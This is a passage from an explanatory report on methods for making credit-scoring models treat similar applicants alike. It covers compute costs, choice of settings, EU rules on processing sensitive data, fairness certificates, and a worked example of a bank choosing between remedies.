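| worst-case search with 20 steps | about 20 |

AntiDRO takes less compute than its number of samples suggests, because it computes gradients only for the sample with the highest loss. A search like the one in SenSR computes gradients at every step. When Vargo and colleagues ran SenSR on Compas, they set it to take ten steps along the sensitive directions and ten in all directions.

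BuDRO's search compares every person in the training data with every other, which makes about 1.3 billion pairs on Adult. Training took 24 minutes on average, compared with just over three minutes for ordinary XGBoost. BuDRO built only 200 trees, against XGBoost's 1,000, so each tree took about 36 times as long, even with a graphics processor. Vargo and colleagues suggest listing each person's near neighbours in advance. With 100 neighbours each, this would cut the comparisons to 3.6 million.

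For tables of this size, the extra computation takes minutes or hours, which rarely affects the choice of method. It matters more for a large language model, where even one extra prediction per example can nearly double the computation needed for training. Neither method slows the finished model.

### Choosing the settings

The builder has to find each method's main setting by trial. This is the augmentation ratio for added data and the weight λ for the penalty. The ratio is easier to interpret than λ because it means the same thing with any model or loss. But its effect depends on the generator and the model, and adding too many copies can reverse the gap. The builder also has to choose the thresholds for counting people as comparable and check the generator's output.

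A penalty's scale varies more between datasets. BuDRO's limit on the average distance worked best at 0.4 on Adult and 0.12 on Compas. The model's other settings may need to change too. On Adult, Vargo and colleagues used trees up to 3 questions deep for ordinary XGBoost and up to 14 for BuDRO. A builder who adds a remedy but keeps the old settings could blame the remedy for a poor result the settings caused.

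In Li and colleagues' tests, results from augmentation and AntiDRO barely varied between random seeds, unlike those from SenSeI and LCIFR. They attribute this stability to realistic samples and to leaving the optimisation almost unchanged. AntiDRO is stable even though it also changes the loss, so the instability of the other two probably comes from the search for altered inputs and not from penalties in general. The tests may overstate the stability of antidote data, because if every run used the same generated records, the results leave out any variation from retraining the generator.

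If a builder tries five settings with five seeds each, that makes 25 runs. When an ordinary run takes ten minutes, augmentation at 50% needs about six hours, plus time for the generator. A penalty with one partner needs about eight hours, and a 20-step search could need more than three days. All three also require enough real comparable pairs outside the training set to measure the gap, and these may be harder to find than computing time.

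### Legal access to sensitive data

The builder generally has to know people's sensitive attributes during training, but the finished model doesn't need them. Kumar and Rose used race to augment the data and evaluate the results, but didn't give it to their classifiers. Augmenting text is easier, because swapping identity words in a comment doesn't require knowing who wrote it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can process them under the ordinary data protection rules.

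For the special categories, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and permits processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The old rule covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop them or have them developed. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes, the amendments extend the legal basis. It now covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both providers and users of other AI systems. All of them must meet six conditions:

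1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, with strong security and pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
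6. Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

Training the generator that produces antidote data requires real people's sensitive attributes, so the condition on synthetic data does not make this method an easy way to avoid the rules. An organisation would first have to consider whether a generator trained on other data would be enough. The ban on access by other parties could also stop a bank from sending data on customers' ethnic origin to an outside company that builds the generator or trains the model.

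Deleting a real customer's record may not be enough if the bank keeps the antidote record copied from it, because the two may differ in only one discrete feature and a few small amounts. The same problem applies to a list of matched pairs for a penalty. The bank may also need the data again when it retrains the model.

Article 4a permits this processing but doesn't require anyone to correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems have separate duties to correct it, which apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that assess people's creditworthiness. In the United States, lenders may not have the data.

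### Guarantees for unseen people

Neither method guarantees that two similar new applicants will get similar scores. Training narrows the score gap for the samples it uses, but the model can behave differently between those samples. A finite penalty weight λ can also leave some of the gap. A small average gap on test data is evidence that the average gap will be small for applicants like those tested, but it doesn't prove that the gap will be small for a particular applicant.

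LCIFR's certificates cover only decisions, but a certificate can also prove that the gap in scores between similar people doesn't exceed a stated limit. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of certificate. A local certificate covers everyone similar to one given person. A global certificate covers every possible input, including unrealistic ones such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a business loan. A distributional certificate proves a limit on the average gap for every population close enough to the observed one.

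To compute a local certificate, their program draws a box around everyone who counts as similar and calculates upper and lower bounds on the scores the network could give anyone inside. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, so a bank could do it for each applicant. The calculated range can be wider than the true one. Suppose a network computes the same number twice, always between 0 and 1, and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a program that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors build up in larger networks.

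Certified training adds this provable limit, multiplied by a weight, to the loss. It is a gap penalty on the largest gap the program can't rule out, rather than on the gap for one chosen pair. Wicker and colleagues tested it on US census data with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives the limits they could prove for networks that predict whether someone earns over $50,000.

| Training | Accuracy | Average local limit | Limit for nearby populations |
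|---|---|---|---|
| sex column deleted | 82.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| certified, local | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| certified, distributional | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The 0.999 in the first row means that the program could prove almost nothing about the network, not that the network treated similar people in opposite ways. Local certified training gave useful limits and was only 1.1 points less accurate than SenSR. The strictest version lost 9.5 points of accuracy compared with deleting the column. Even its limit of 0.042 applies to an average, so an individual could still face a larger gap.

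Global certificates require far more computation. Wicker and colleagues cite an earlier method that took up to 12 hours on several graphics processors to train a network with 32 hidden units. One of their own distributional methods trained a network with 4,096 units on a laptop in under an hour. They note that models used in practice may be even larger.

Trees allow a different kind of proof, because they divide all possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and give every input in a box the same score. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) look for pairs of boxes where changing a sensitive attribute, along with small changes to other features, reverses the decision. Their program calculates upper and lower bounds on the share of possible inputs affected, and the bounds tighten the longer it runs. It works on a finished model, however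 it was trained, but the user needs access to the trees. The share also counts combinations of features that no real applicant has, so 1% of possible inputs could describe many of a bank's customers or none.

BuDRO's search can check a model for individual unfairness using only the model's scores. The builder compares the ordinary average loss with the highest average loss the search can produce by moving people's labels to similar training records. Vargo and colleagues prove that this difference becomes reliable as the dataset grows, if the data covers all kinds of people. Their proof also assumes that the loss can't change abruptly between nearly identical people. A tree's score can change abruptly, so for trees the check is better treated as a demanding test than as a guarantee.

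All these proofs depend on the definition of similarity, so a certified model can still be unfair in any way that the definition allows.

### A choice for two users

A bank uses a tree-based tool on a supplier's servers. It can upload records and download scores, but can't see the trees or change the loss. That leaves augmentation and deletion. The bank sets aside real pairs of comparable men and women, then trains a generator on its own computers. It deletes the sex column from all the records before uploading them, and caps the augmentation ratio at 100%, or one copy per person. Suppose five runs of each option give these averages on the pairs it set aside:

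| Training data | Mean gap | Gap that 5% of pairs exceed | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| original records | 0.080 | 0.21 | 0.842 |
| sex column deleted | 0.064 | 0.19 | 0.841 |
| deleted, with 50% generated records | 0.052 | 0.18 | 0.839 |
| deleted, with 100% generated records | 0.046 | 0.18 | 0.836 |

If the bank has set a limit of 0.05 on the mean gap and the error rates at its lending threshold are acceptable, it should choose the last option. But under that option, 5% of pairs still differ by more than 0.18, which is enough to change many decisions. The bank could generate a comparable version of each new applicant and have a loan officer review the case if the two decisions differ. If the supplier later provides the trees, the bank could also check them with Zhao and colleagues' method.

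If the bank wanted to correct for ethnic origin instead, it would have to do the matching and generation itself and remove the ethnic origin column before the upload. It would also need legal advice on whether the remaining records still revealed anyone's origin.

A team that trains its own neural network can use any of these methods, but it should first check whether boosted trees already give a smaller gap and better predictions. If it keeps the network, it can reasonably start with a penalty on the probability gap, using one comparable partner per person and trying perhaps five values of λ. If the data doesn't contain plenty of real pairs, the team needs a generator to create them. If the mean gap falls but some pairs still differ widely, the team can use the same generated samples for AntiDRO before trying a search that needs more computation.

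Certified training makes sense if the team has to prove a limit on how much each applicant's score can differ from the scores of similar people. Suppose the limit is 0.10. If an applicant's local certificate is 0.07, the team can show that anyone its definition counts as similar would get a score within 0.07 of that applicant's. If the certificate is 0.15, the model may still be treating the applicant fairly, but the team can't prove it and should send the case for review.
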